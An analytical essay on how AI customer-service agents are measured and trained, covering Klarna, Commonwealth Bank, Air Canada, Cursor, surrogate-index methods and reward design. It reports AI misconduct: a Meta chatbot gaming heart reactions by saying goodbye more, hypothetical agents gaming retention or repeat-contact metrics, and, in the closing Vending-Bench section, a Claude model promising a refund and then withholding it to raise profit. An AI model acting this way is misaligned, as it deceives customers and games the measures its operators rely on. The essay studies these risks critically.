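Klarna, a Swedish payments company, kept its AI customer service agent and gave it more work, although its chief executive admitted that the company had put too much weight on cost. Klarna is the usual example of a business that went too far with AI customer service, but the common account is largely wrong in saying that it replaced its staff with a chatbot, found that the service was poor and had to hire people back. Klarna doesn't seem to have published any figure for customers lost.

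Judging a deployment requires knowing which metric guided it, whether that metric changed the agent's behaviour, whether anyone measured retention or trust, and what else could explain the result. Companies usually publish only the first of these.

### Klarna's first month

Klarna lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, so customers contact it about things like refunds, returns and due dates. In February 2024, Klarna announced results from the first month of an AI service agent powered by OpenAI:

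| Measure | Klarna's figure |
|---|---|
| Conversations | 2.3 million, two-thirds of its customer service chats |
| Equivalent workload | 700 full-time staff |
| Time for a customer to resolve a problem | Under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before |
| Repeat inquiries | Down 25% |
| Satisfaction score | On par with human staff |

Klarna expected the agent to improve its results by $40 million, Fortune reported.

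The time saving is hard to interpret. Divided among 700 people, 2.3 million conversations come to about 3,300 each. Someone who works 160 hours a month would have less than three minutes for each conversation, far short of 11. Staff may have handled several chats at once, or the 11 minutes may have included time in a queue. The AI agent may also have taken the shortest chats, in which case it wasn't nine minutes faster on the same problem.

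An AI agent can match staff on customer satisfaction more easily when staff get the harder questions. Julie Geller, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told CX Dive (2025) that Klarna's agent was taking the high-volume, simple requests. Suppose customers with easy questions rate staff 4.5 out of 5 and the AI agent 4.2, while customers with hard questions rate staff 4.2. If the agent takes all the easy questions, it and the staff both average 4.2, even though staff would have averaged 4.5 on the questions the agent answered.

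In this example, the company's overall average would reveal the problem, falling from 4.4 to 4.2 if there were two easy questions for every hard one. Klarna later reported that satisfaction had stayed steady after the rollout. If that result covers all its customers, it is better evidence than the comparison with staff, though it leaves out everyone who didn't answer the survey.

The fall in repeat inquiries is the most encouraging figure, because it depends on what customers did after the conversation. But it could mean that fewer contacts failed or that fewer customers came back after a failure. Suppose 25% of contacts fail and 80% of those customers come back, so 20% of contacts lead to a repeat. That figure drops to 15% if only about 19% of contacts fail, or if the failure rate stays the same and only 60% of those customers come back. Klarna credits the agent's accuracy, but the announcement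 came after just one month, so customers hadn't had long to return.

These figures don't show whether a metric changed the agent's behaviour, and Klarna hasn't described training the agent to raise any of them. The little outside evidence suggests that the agent doesn't trap customers. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tried it in 2024 and called it "underwhelming" because it recited the help documents and then quickly passed him to a human, though he praised it for not making things up. That was one person's test, but an agent built purely for containment would presumably have taken longer to transfer him.

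### What Klarna changed in 2025

Klarna kept cutting costs through 2024. In December, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Fortune that staff were rallying to use AI to work more efficiently, and that he had promised them a share of the gains through faster pay rises. The company said it had hired nobody for a year.

In May 2025, Klarna's CEO, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He said customers should always be able to reach a human and that Klarna was recruiting to make sure they could.

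Klarna started recruiting with a pilot of two freelance agents, who could choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden, according to *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025). Apart from hiring freelancers for its outsourced service, Klarna was still not replacing employees who left. A spokesperson said the company was "very much still AI-first".

Siemiatkowski's statement is the closest thing in any published deployment to an admission that a company judged its service by the wrong measure, but that measure was cost, not resolution rate or satisfaction. A company can lower service quality to save money even if its AI agent isn't trained on a score.

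It isn't clear that the drop in quality Siemiatkowski described was in the AI agent's work. News reports took his remark to be about the AI agent, and *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* (Fisher, 2025) reported that the pursuit of AI had lowered service standards. But Siemiatkowski was talking about how Klarna had organised its service, and his remedy was to invest in human support. *Klarna Promises Customers 'Human Connection' Amid AI Adoption* (PYMNTS) reported that Klarna also launched an "always human" initiative, which he said gave employees more time for difficult problems and reduced the company's dependence on outsourcing. Some of the drop in quality may therefore have been in the outsourced human service.

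Later that month, Klarna reported that customer satisfaction had held steady. If quality had fallen, the satisfaction score may not have reflected it, as critics of the score would expect. Or the decline may have affected too few customers to move the average, since people with complicated problems, who most need a good human agent, are a minority.

Klarna's other service figures from that month appear to repeat its first-month results. A spokesperson told CX Dive that response times had improved by 82% and repeat issues had fallen by 25%. The first-month drop from 11 minutes to 2 is also an 82% improvement.

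Siemiatkowski later disputed that Klarna was retreating from AI. In CX Today's *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, he said that the AI agent was now doing the work of 800 full-time staff. He thought AI often handled basic tasks, such as checking a payment, more efficiently, while customers with complex problems tended to be happier with a skilled human. That is a sensible way to divide the work, but it means that a single satisfaction score can't describe how well the service handles both kinds of request.

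### Whether the agent saved money

By November 2025, Klarna put the agent's workload at more than 853 full-time staff and its savings at $60 million. Yet a later CX Dive article pointed out that the company's spending on customer service and operations had gone up in the third quarter. The first three quarters look like this:

| Customer service and operations | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $57 million | $51 million |
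| Second quarter | $47 million | $48 million |
| Third quarter | $42 million | $50 million |
| Total | $146 million | $149 million |

Klarna's spending on service and operations barely changed while its business grew quickly. According to Klarna's *Second Quarter 2025 Results* (2025), the value of purchases through its network rose from $25.0 billion to $31.2 billion in a year, so service and operations cost about 18% less per dollar of purchases. Klarna may have saved money without reducing its total spending, by avoiding hiring hundreds of people to keep up with growth.

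Klarna says its customer service cost per transaction fell from $0.32 to $0.19 between the first quarters of 2023 and 2025, but the AI agent can't account for the whole drop because it launched about halfway through that period. The cost per transaction also falls when fewer purchases go wrong, whoever answers the questions. Klarna's accounts combine customer service with operations, so outsiders can't see what the chats alone cost.

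Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research company Forrester, was much more critical. She told CX Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted to cost containment" and was almost "the poster child for bad AI deployment". She said customers had complained of generic answers and Klarna had laid off people who knew the business well. She also wondered how much Klarna had shaped its account of the savings for investors before its stock-market listing in September 2025. She warned that customers eventually get fed up and leave, but this was a prediction, and she gave no count of customers who had left.

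### Whether Klarna's customers left

Klarna's number of active consumers kept rising, from 85 million in mid-2024 to 111 million a year later and about 118 million at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. In its second-quarter 2026 results, Klarna (2026) reported more than 120 million, with revenue per active consumer up 24%.

These totals don't show whether customers minded the AI agent, because Klarna counts anyone who has bought something, made a payment or logged in during the past 12 months. A customer who stops using Klarna in January after a useless chat can still count as active in December. Klarna also said that adding users of Stocard, its loyalty-card app, contributed to the rise to 111 million.

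The total also combines people who join with people who leave, so it doesn't show churn. Starting from 85 million, Klarna could reach 111 million by losing 8.5 million and gaining 34.5 million, or by losing 17 million and gaining 43 million. Churn would be twice as high in the second case.

Even a serious effect would not show in numbers this large. If one customer in a hundred left Klarna after a conversation with the agent, then at 2.3 million conversations a month Klarna would lose about 276,000 people a year, or 0.25% of its 111 million customers. New customers would replace them in a few days at the rate Klarna was growing.

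Klarna's revenue per consumer isn't a much better guide to customer service. It fell from $29 to $27 in the year to mid-2025, while Klarna was adding Stocard users. It has since risen strongly, while longer loans that earn interest were growing quickly.

The closest thing to a published measure of trust is Klarna's Net Promoter Score, which Siemiatkowski put at 73 in late 2025. That is high, but it covers the whole company. A customer might recommend Klarna for its interest-free instalments and still have a low opinion of the AI agent. Separating the agent's effect from that of Klarna's other services would require comparing customers who used the agent with similar customers who dealt with a human.

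According to its annual report for 2025, Klarna tracks complaints about privacy and marketing but hasn't set targets with deadlines for its effects on consumers.

Klarna's figures allow a rough estimate of how much added churn would cancel its gains from the AI agent. The $40 million it expected to gain in the first year, divided by 27.6 million conversations at the first month's pace, comes to about $1.45 per conversation. In the second quarter of 2025, Klarna kept about 38% of its revenue after processing, funding and credit losses, or roughly $10 a year from an average customer. At that margin and the 80% retention assumed in the earlier subscription example, a percentage point of retention is worth 33 cents per customer. Klarna would therefore lose money on a conversation with the AI agent only if it made the customer more than four percentage points more likely to leave. If that effect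 were permanent, the threshold would be about 1.2 points.

This estimate is crude because Klarna doesn't publish its retention rate, and because people who contact customer service may use the company more than average and so be worth more. But four points is a lot for a routine question about a due date. Klarna could plausibly have made its service worse, annoyed a fair number of people, and still profited from the deployment. The threshold is much easier to reach for a dispute over a large purchase.

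### Klarna in 2026

According to WhiteSight's *Klarna Strategy Playbook 2026* (2026), Klarna's AI agent now handles 80% of customer service chats, up from two-thirds at launch, with no reduction in satisfaction scores. The analyst report cites Klarna's annual report and press releases. In November, Klarna also announced a separate AI personal assistant that finds and buys products over WhatsApp and iMessage, which suggests that the company still trusts AI to deal with its customers.

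The same month, IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) still listed Klarna among companies rehiring after their AI systems had failed to deliver. Klarna did resume hiring people, but it added them alongside an AI agent that kept growing.

### Booking.com's falling service costs

*When AI Optimizes the Wrong Thing*, published in March 2026 by the management consultancy Bain, argues that most companies use AI to cut the cost of each contact and slowly damage their customer base. Bain offers Booking.com, whose executives treat service as an investment in future revenue, as an example of a better approach. It reports that the travel site's service cost per reservation fell by roughly 10% in a year, while problems were resolved faster, satisfaction rose and fewer customers needed a live agent.

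These results suggest that cheaper service need not be worse. Satisfaction rose while the cost of service per booking fell, as would happen if the agent were solving more problems. Bookings also grew at a double-digit rate, so Booking.com's total spending on service must have stayed roughly level or risen (10% more bookings at 10% less each comes to 99% of the original cost).

But the published evidence for this long-term approach is almost entirely short-term metrics. Bain gives no figure for retention, repeat bookings or customer lifetime value. Live-agent contacts might also have fallen because customers found it harder to reach a person, though the rise in satisfaction makes that less likely.

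The savings could also have other explanations. Some service costs are fixed, so the cost per reservation falls as bookings grow. A year with fewer cancelled flights would bring fewer complaints. Clearer booking pages might prevent questions from arising. Bain doesn't compare customers who encountered the new AI tools with similar customers who didn't, so it can't separate the tools' effect from these others.

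Bain also has an interest in the conclusion, because it advises companies on customer loyalty and would like them to believe that measuring relationship value pays. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but the article probably includes Booking.com because its results fitted the argument, and companies with the same philosophy and worse results would be unlikely to appear.

The article's main example of failure is even weaker evidence. Rob, who works for Bain, had wiped his lost phone and needed his carrier to reconnect it after he found it. The carrier's chatbot offered three options he had already tried and asked him to sign in, which required a text message he couldn't receive. He eventually reached a human agent, who couldn't activate the service either, and Rob gave up after two hours. A technician in the carrier's shop fixed the phone in under five minutes. Bain concludes that the carrier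 had measured success by how many people it kept away from staff. That may well be right, but Bain infers the metric from Rob's experience and presents no evidence from inside the company. Rob was also still a customer when he went to the shop.

### Commonwealth Bank's missing calls

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August, the bank reversed the cuts, apologised and accepted that the jobs hadn't been redundant.

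The bank's guiding metric was the number of calls the bot kept away from staff, which is close to containment. Even if the figure was accurate, it wouldn't have justified the cuts on its own. If each call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls come to about 333 hours, or the weekly work of nine people. Allowing for breaks and quiet periods might double the number of people needed. The calls would have had to last about 50 minutes each to account for the work of all 45 employees. The bank may have had other reasons to think it could do without them.

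Nothing published suggests that the metric changed how the bot behaved. The bank also didn't report whether customers left or trusted the bank less, and the extra calls could have had causes unrelated to the bot. The case is better evidence that managers can misread a metric. A bot can keep 2,000 calls a week away from staff while the total number of calls grows by more than that, including calls from people the bot failed to help.

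### False answers at Air Canada and Cursor

Two of the most famous failures in AI customer service involved false answers, and neither is evidence of metric pressure. In the first, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after a death in the family. The chatbot said that a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow applications after the trip, and the airline refused to pay.

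In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot had said, and found it liable for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Ivanova writes that the airline had to give back $880, but that was the amount Moffatt claimed.

Moffatt's conversation with Air Canada's chatbot took place in November 2022, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. Nobody has shown that the airline chose or trained it to raise containment rates or satisfaction scores. It could have given the same wrong answer even if the airline had never measured anything. Even so, the conversation would probably have looked like a success until the refund claim came in.

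In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for writing code, were being logged out when they switched between computers. The company's AI support agent, which signed its emails "Sam", told one of them that this was expected under a new policy limiting each subscription to one device, but no such policy existed. Programmers often work on several machines, and some who read about the reply online announced that they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of the founders, apologised and said that a security change had probably caused the problem and that the company would label AI replies to support emails.

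The Cursor case is unusual because people publicly gave the false answer as their reason for leaving. The harm reached people who had never contacted support and so couldn't appear in its metrics. But the company didn't publish how many people cancelled, and some may have changed their minds once they learned that the policy didn't exist. As with Air Canada, there is no evidence that a resolution target led the agent to invent the policy, and language models also make things up when nobody rewards them for closing conversations.

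### Field studies of sales and complaints

Researchers have fewer famous examples but can better rule out other explanations. Intercom's randomised experiment with delayed replies didn't follow customers afterwards, but two other studies measured outcomes that matter more to a company than a score.

*Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments with millions of users and products on a large cross-border online shopping platform. Over six months in 2023 and 2024, the platform tried generative AI in seven parts of its business. Four of the uses raised sales, with a combined value of about $5 per consumer per year. The largest increase, 16.3%, came from a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought, while the smallest effect was zero. Less experienced shoppers responded more strongly, perhaps because they had more questions.

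Because the platform assigned the AI at random and kept prices the same, differences between the shoppers can't easily explain the result. This is strong evidence that an AI agent can earn a company money by helping customers, not only by replacing staff. The benefit also depended on what service customers would have had without the AI. An agent can improve service more easily when it answers questions that would otherwise go unanswered than when it replaces a good employee.

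Sales are a short-term outcome. A shopper might buy more because the chatbot explained the product well, or because it made the product sound better than it was, as the chatbots trained on immediate ratings did. Nothing suggests that the platform's chatbot misled anyone, but repeat purchases over the next year would better test whether customers were glad they had listened to it. Questions before a purchase also differ from complaints after one, because resolving a complaint often costs the company money.

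The second study concerns service after the sale. In *Voice-Based AI in Call Center Customer Service* (2023), Wang, Huang and colleagues studied a large telecoms company that replaced its "press one for billing" menus with a system customers could talk to. They used its introduction as a natural experiment and measured call length, requests for human staff and complaints.

At first, customers spent longer with the new system and asked for a human more often, but both effects faded. Complaints fell and stayed lower. For simple requests, they fell among both new and experienced users, but for complex requests they fell only among experienced users, which suggests that customers had to learn how to get what they needed from the system.

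A manager who looked only at containment and handle time in the first few weeks would have thought the new system worse than the old menus and might have removed it. Those metrics would have underrated a good agent while its customers were still getting used to it, whereas critics usually fault short-term metrics for overrating bad agents.

The study compared the system with a phone menu, which is easy to improve on, and it predates the current generation of AI service agents. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of harm, since people who give up on a company may not complain. Still, a complaint comes from the customer and doesn't depend on how the system classified the call. A telecoms company knows when a customer cancels, so it could run the same comparison on churn.

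## Training for the long run, and how that can go wrong

To train an AI service agent to keep customers, a company first has to find out which agents keep them, either by running an experiment for months or by using a prediction accurate enough to replace the experiment. It also has to check why customers stay, because an agent can raise retention by making it hard for them to leave.

### Testing on customers instead of conversations

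Intercom usually randomises its A/B tests by conversation, although Tabacof notes that randomising by user is more common. As a result, its delay experiment couldn't measure how a slower agent affects retention. It would have missed an effect like the one in a Google finding cited in Tabacof's post, where a half-second delay cut repeat traffic by 20% and the loss persisted after the delay ended.

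A customer's decision to cancel reflects their whole experience of the company, so a company comparing two versions of an agent has to assign each customer to one version and keep them on it for every contact. If it instead assigns each conversation to a version at random, with equal odds, three-quarters of the customers who have three conversations will meet both versions, and the company can't tell which version led any of them to cancel.

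Detecting a rise in yearly churn from 20% to 21% then takes, by the usual rule of thumb,

$$n \approx \frac{16 \times 0.20 \times 0.80}{0.01^2} = 25{,}600$$

customers in each group. This assumes that everyone in the test actually deals with the agent. If the company assigned its whole customer base and only a tenth of them ever contacted support, each group would need about 2.6 million people, so it is much better to assign customers when they first make contact. With 1,000 new contacts a day, a company could fill both groups in about seven weeks, though it would still have to wait a year for everyone's renewal date to pass.

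The wait can be worth it. One percentage point of retention is worth $3.33 for the subscription customer with a $100 margin. Across 365,000 such customers a year, that comes to about $1.2 million.

### Holdout groups

Google had a similar problem with advertising. Showing more ads brings in money today but may teach people to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) measured this slow change in behaviour in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* by keeping the same browsers, identified by cookies, in the same group for months. The change was hard to detect because the immediate effect of the extra ads was much larger and varied with the season.

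They followed the test with a period in which both groups saw the same ads, so any remaining difference had to come from what people had learned earlier. A company could compare two AI service agents the same way, by switching everyone to agent A after six months. If agent B's former customers then asked for a human sooner than agent A's did, B had probably taught them not to rely on the AI.

This method gives no answer until the end, so the Google team added a second comparison. Each day they gave the new ads to a fresh random set of browsers that had otherwise seen the old ones. The long-exposed and newly exposed browsers saw the same ads that day, so only their past experience differed. Across ten changes to the ad system, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly following

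$$U(t) = U_\infty\,(1 - e^{-kt})$$

where *U*<sub>∞</sub> is the eventual change and *k* sets how quickly people learn. According to *Focus on the Long-Term*, the team's research paper, the main cause was the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked. Google went on to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

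Short tests can miss most of a slow effect. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They report that a change in ranking on social media can take about a month to have half its eventual effect on daily use. If that effect follows the curve above, a one-week test would measure 15% of it and a three-month test 88%. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, kept almost 35 million listeners of the Pandora music service in fixed groups for 21 months. Listeners were three times as sensitive to extra ads as a month-long test would have suggested. People contact customer service far less often than they search the web or play music, so they may take even longer to form an opinion of an agent.

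A company can also use a holdout group to judge many changes together. Facebook has kept some users out of all the changes in its A/B tests to measure their combined effect, as Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. An AI vendor could similarly leave 2% of customers on last year's agent to test whether hundreds of small changes, each adopted because it raised the resolution rate, had together made customers more or less likely to stay. The customers in the holdout would miss any real improvements, which is a good reason to keep the group small.

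### How often short tests mislead

Most of the experts at the workshop thought it was rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time. This is a good reason not to assume that every rise in a short-term metric will be followed by a loss.

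However, the Netflix analysis used early measurements of the outcome the company cared about, in the way that first-month use of a service is an early measurement of long-term use. A resolution rate isn't an early measurement of renewals. Two months is also a short time for a customer with an annual contract. The experts admitted that systematic public evidence is scarce, partly because companies tend to stop tests that begin badly and so never find out which ones would have recovered.

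The known reversals often involve quality that users take time to notice:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| Facebook removed some quality checks from its rankings | After a month, most measures of activity were higher | After two years, activity was lower |
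| YouTube demoted "trashy" videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, it was higher than in the holdout group |
| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | People did more searching for the same task | People gradually came back less often |

A wrong answer about a double charge is like a clickbait headline in that people respond well at first and learn only later that they were misled. A faster search of the help articles is more like an ordinary product improvement, and a short test will probably measure its value correctly.

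### Predicting renewals from early signals

A company that can't wait a year for every test can predict the long-term outcome from several early ones. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that combines two datasets. The older one records customers' early behaviour and whether they eventually renewed. The newer one, from an experiment, records which agent each customer had and the customer's early behaviour, but not yet whether the customer renewed.

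The company first uses the older data to calculate the surrogate index, which is the expected outcome for a customer with given early signals:

$$\mu(s,x) = E[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x\,]$$

Here *Y* is renewal, *S* is the set of early signals, such as repeat contacts and logins, and *X* is what the company knew about the customer beforehand. It then compares the average prediction for the two randomly assigned groups:

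$$\hat\tau = E[\,\mu(S,X) \mid \text{agent B}\,] - E[\,\mu(S,X) \mid \text{agent A}\,]$$

To take the simplest case, suppose that 70% of past customers who got in touch again within 30 days later renewed, compared with 82% of the others. If agent B cuts repeat contacts from 20% to 15%, the index predicts that the renewal rate will rise by 0.6 percentage points (5% of the 12-point gap).

The prediction gives the true effect if three assumptions hold. The company must assign agents at random, or at least adjust for whatever influenced the assignment. The signals must also mean the same thing in the new data as in the old. The remaining assumption is surrogacy, which requires that the agent affects renewal only through the measured signals. If *W* is the agent a customer had, then

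$$W \perp\!\!\!\perp Y \mid S, X$$

This assumes that once the company knows a customer's signals and background, knowing which agent they had would not improve its prediction of whether they renew. The company can't test this assumption with the two datasets, because neither records both which agent a customer had and whether they renewed.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California whose long-term results were already known. They set aside the later outcomes for one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three other sites. Signals from the first six quarters gave estimates that were close to the effects measured over nine years and had a 35% smaller standard error. The index is more precise because it leaves out changes in employment that the early signals can't predict. Sigerson and colleagues warn that this precision can be misleading,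 since the margin of error doesn't account for the chance that the assumptions are wrong.

Past behaviour can also be a poor guide to cause and effect. Customers who contact a company twice may leave because of the second contact, or because they had a worse problem to begin with. Hidden causes of this kind misled ordinary statistical comparisons of Pandora's data, which suggested that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions. Goli and colleagues' experiment found that more ads increased them, presumably because some listeners paid to escape the ads. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a correction for hidden causes. Companies can also avoid much of this problem by learning the link between early and late outcomes from past experiments, though few have run enough long ones.

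### Training an agent on the prediction

Using an index to compare two finished agents is much safer than training an agent to raise it. The true effect of an agent on renewals can be written as

$$\Delta Y = \beta\,\Delta S + \delta$$

where *β*Δ*S* is the part that passes through the signals and *δ* is everything else. Surrogacy means that *δ* is zero. Training rewards the agent for increasing the first part, and gives it no reason to keep *δ* from becoming negative.

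An agent could learn, for example, to tell customers that a review of their double charge will take 35 days. Repeat contacts within 30 days might then halve from 20% to 10%. The index would predict a 1.2-point rise in renewals, because 30 days without a repeat contact used to mean that the problem was probably solved. But these customers would still be waiting for their £60. If that made renewals 3 points lower than predicted, renewals would fall by 1.8 points.

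Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks may predict purchases well when ads are informative, but an advertiser who switches to clickbait will get clicks without purchases. One of the workshop's experts described a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and day 60, then sends people a notification every seven days. Something like this happened when Meta trained a chatbot on heart reactions, which are an early sign of return visits. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often.

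The company could make the index harder to game by adding more signals, such as whether the refund arrived, whether the customer phoned instead, and whether they were still using the product two months later. But a new agent keeps affecting customers after the signals are collected, so surrogacy can fail even when the index isn't being gamed. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment. A sensible compromise is to use the index to choose between versions and keep a small holdout group to check whether customers renew as predicted.

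### Discounts at the Boston Globe

In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) used surrogates to reduce churn at *The Boston Globe*. The newspaper wanted to offer discounts to digital subscribers who would otherwise leave, without wasting money on those who would have stayed.

In August 2018, the newspaper offered 806 of about 45,000 subscribers a price of $4.99 a week, down from $6.93, for eight weeks. Yang and colleagues recorded each subscriber's revenue over the next six months and how many articles they read in each of 20 sections. They used older records to predict three-year revenue from these signals, then trained a program to select who should get the discount. It selected 21% of subscribers. The predicted gain was $40 per subscriber over three years, with a 95% interval from $10 to $75.

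A second experiment in 2019 tested six offers, including a gift card and a thank-you email, on about 95,000 subscribers. The best policy gave almost nobody the gift card or the largest discounts, and sent a quarter of subscribers only the email. Its predicted gain was $30 per subscriber. Together, the two policies were worth an estimated $4–5 million over three years.

After 18 months, Yang and colleagues could check the method against the revenue that subscribers in the first experiment had brought in. A policy based on the six-month signals matched one based on 18-month revenue for 72% of subscribers. The six-month policy earned about $8 less per subscriber, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Policies that maximised revenue over the first few months had no detectable benefit. An index based on only one month of signals also failed, because the discount lasted eight weeks and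 one month was too early to capture how subscribers reacted when the price went back up.

This is encouraging evidence that a company can aim for a long-term outcome without waiting to see it. However, the $4–5 million is a forecast of the gain over offering nobody a discount. The program also could do very little to game its index, because it could only choose from a short list of offers. A language model that can write anything to a customer has many more ways to change the signals.

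### Rewards that look past the conversation

Companies could build later outcomes into an agent's training reward in several ways. Some have been tried with language models, mostly in simulations:

| Approach | What it could catch | How an agent could get round it | Tests with language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove credit if the customer returns with the same problem | A wrong explanation discovered on day nine | Discourage customers from coming back | Simulated hindsight, for shopping advice |
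| Penalise exits with the problem unsolved | Customers who give up | Make problems look solved | No published test of this exact reward |
| Limit several metrics at once | Resolutions gained through false promises | Exploit something that has no limit | One limit, on vouchers, with simulated customers |
| Learn across a customer's conversations | Trust that declines over several contacts | Raise the forecast of the customer's value | Memory between conversations, but no reward for retention |

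**Repeat-contact checks** are the simplest. The company waits, say, 30 days before giving a conversation its final score. Intercom already does something similar in its billing when a customer returns to the same conversation, but it hasn't said whether it does so in its training reward. The closest published test is Liang and colleagues' experiment, in which chatbots trained on simulated hindsight gave much better advice. With a real 30-day check, the drawback is that the agent would always learn from month-old conversations.

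**A penalty for unsolved exits** addresses the problem of silence. If a silent exit earns 1 point when the problem was solved and loses *c* points when it wasn't, then the average reward is

$$q - c\,(1-q)$$

where *q* is the chance that the problem was solved. This is positive only if *q* is greater than *c*/(1+*c*). With a handover worth zero and *c* set at 4, the agent gains by letting a customer leave quietly only when there is more than an 80% chance that the problem is solved. The company needs to know what actually happened, so this works best for problems that leave a record, such as a missing refund.

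**Limits on several metrics** stop an agent from trading one kind of harm for another kind of gain. If the company adds its metrics together, ten extra resolutions might make up for three false promises. With limits, the agent maximises its main score *g* subject to

$$E[m_k] \le c_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

where each *m*ₖ is something the company wants to keep low, such as false promises, repeat contacts or long waits for a human. Each limit can have its own adjustable penalty, as Meituan's voucher budget did. The limits have to be compatible, however. An agent that may hand over only 5% of its cases can't also avoid repeat contacts if 20% of its cases need a human.

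**Learning across successive conversations** would come closest to rewarding the relationship itself. The credit for one conversation can include the change in the customer's expected future value:

$$\text{credit} = g_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the company expects $367 in future profit from the customer with the double charge. The agent saves $5 by explaining the charge away. When the customer returns angry on day nine, the company expects only $350. If we ignore the discount over so short a time, the first conversation gets a credit of −$12 instead of $5. The agent can therefore learn from the damage before the customer cancels. But *V* is also a prediction, so an agent trained on it could game it, just as it could game a surrogate index.

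Agents can already carry lessons from one conversation to another. In *MemOrb*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a short reflection after each simulated e-commerce case and gave it the most relevant ones in later cases. After ten rounds of 53 tasks about household appliances, DeepSeek-V3 had solved 75% with this memory and 66% without it. The version without memory had risen from 25% even though it couldn't learn, so the figures seem to count every task solved at least once. On clothing tasks, memory added less than three percentage points. Huang and colleagues scored the agents on completing the customer's request, not on whether the customer would come back.

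No published experiment seems to have trained a language-model service agent with real customer retention as the reward. The evidence for such rewards comes from simulations, other kinds of products and other kinds of decisions.

### Keeping customers who want to leave

A company can keep customers without helping them, so even a perfect measure of retention would not show whether customers benefit. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and designed its cancellation process, which it called "Iliad", to deter them from leaving. Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* reports that, according to the complaint, the process involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. It also cites internal documents, obtained by Insider, showing that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon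 introduced the process.

On a retention chart, that drop would look the same as an improvement in service. For the subscription customer in the earlier example, cutting yearly churn by 14%, from 20% to 17.2%, would raise lifetime value from $367 to about $404, even though the product was no better.

In an amended complaint, the FTC alleged that when people phoned to cancel their membership, Amazon's policy required service staff to send them to the online process, even though the staff could have cancelled it themselves. It also alleged that executives slowed or rejected simpler designs because they would hurt profits. No AI agent was involved, but an agent that could cancel memberships and was rewarded for retention might also learn to send customers to a web page, without anyone at the company deciding on that policy.

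Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion civil penalty, to settle FTC allegations that it duped customers (Ho, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers*). The company told Fortune that it and its executives "have always followed the law" (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*). The settlement requires Amazon to let people cancel by the same method they used to sign up, and the FTC says the process can't be difficult, costly or time-consuming. A revised order later raised the maximum refund from $51 to $200 (Lake, *Amazon is cutting checks to millions of customers*), and the FTC (2026) announced additional payments in September.

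Contracts can create the same incentive for an AI vendor. Sierra, which sells AI service agents, has listed a "saved cancellation" among the outcomes its clients can pay for. If the vendor is paid when the conversation ends, this is another per-interaction metric, even though it sounds like a measure of the relationship.

Suppose 100 customers ask to cancel, and the client pays its vendor $10 for each one who is saved. One agent finds out what is wrong and persuades 15 to stay, all of whom are still customers three months later. Another keeps asking questions and making offers until 30 give up trying to cancel, but 20 of those leave within three months. The second agent earns the vendor $300 instead of $150 and leaves the client with five fewer customers. If the client paid after three months, the first agent would earn more, but only because those 20 customers managed to leave. If cancelling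 stayed difficult enough, the second agent would still earn more. To prevent that, the contract would also have to count whether the remaining customers used the product, complained or disputed the charges.

### Profit over a simulated year

Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, gives a model a simulated vending-machine business to run for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices and answers customers' emails, and its score is the money it has at the end. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had made more money than any earlier model, partly by acting dishonestly. Claude promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it, reasoning that every dollar counted.

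A longer horizon therefore didn't make the agent treat the customer honestly. A year of profit can reflect the value of a good reputation only if cheated customers find out and then buy less. An unpaid $3 refund may not affect the seller's income at all, because it may matter too little to the customer and be too hard for others to hear about.

The model had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, which few companies would give a service agent. The result shows how a model can respond to such instructions, but not what training on long-run profit would do. The model may also have recognised that the customers weren't real. Anthropic has since released several models, which may behave differently. Claude Opus 4.8 almost never made false claims in the tests of refunds and billing disputes described earlier, though the instructions in those tests put less extreme pressure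 on it.

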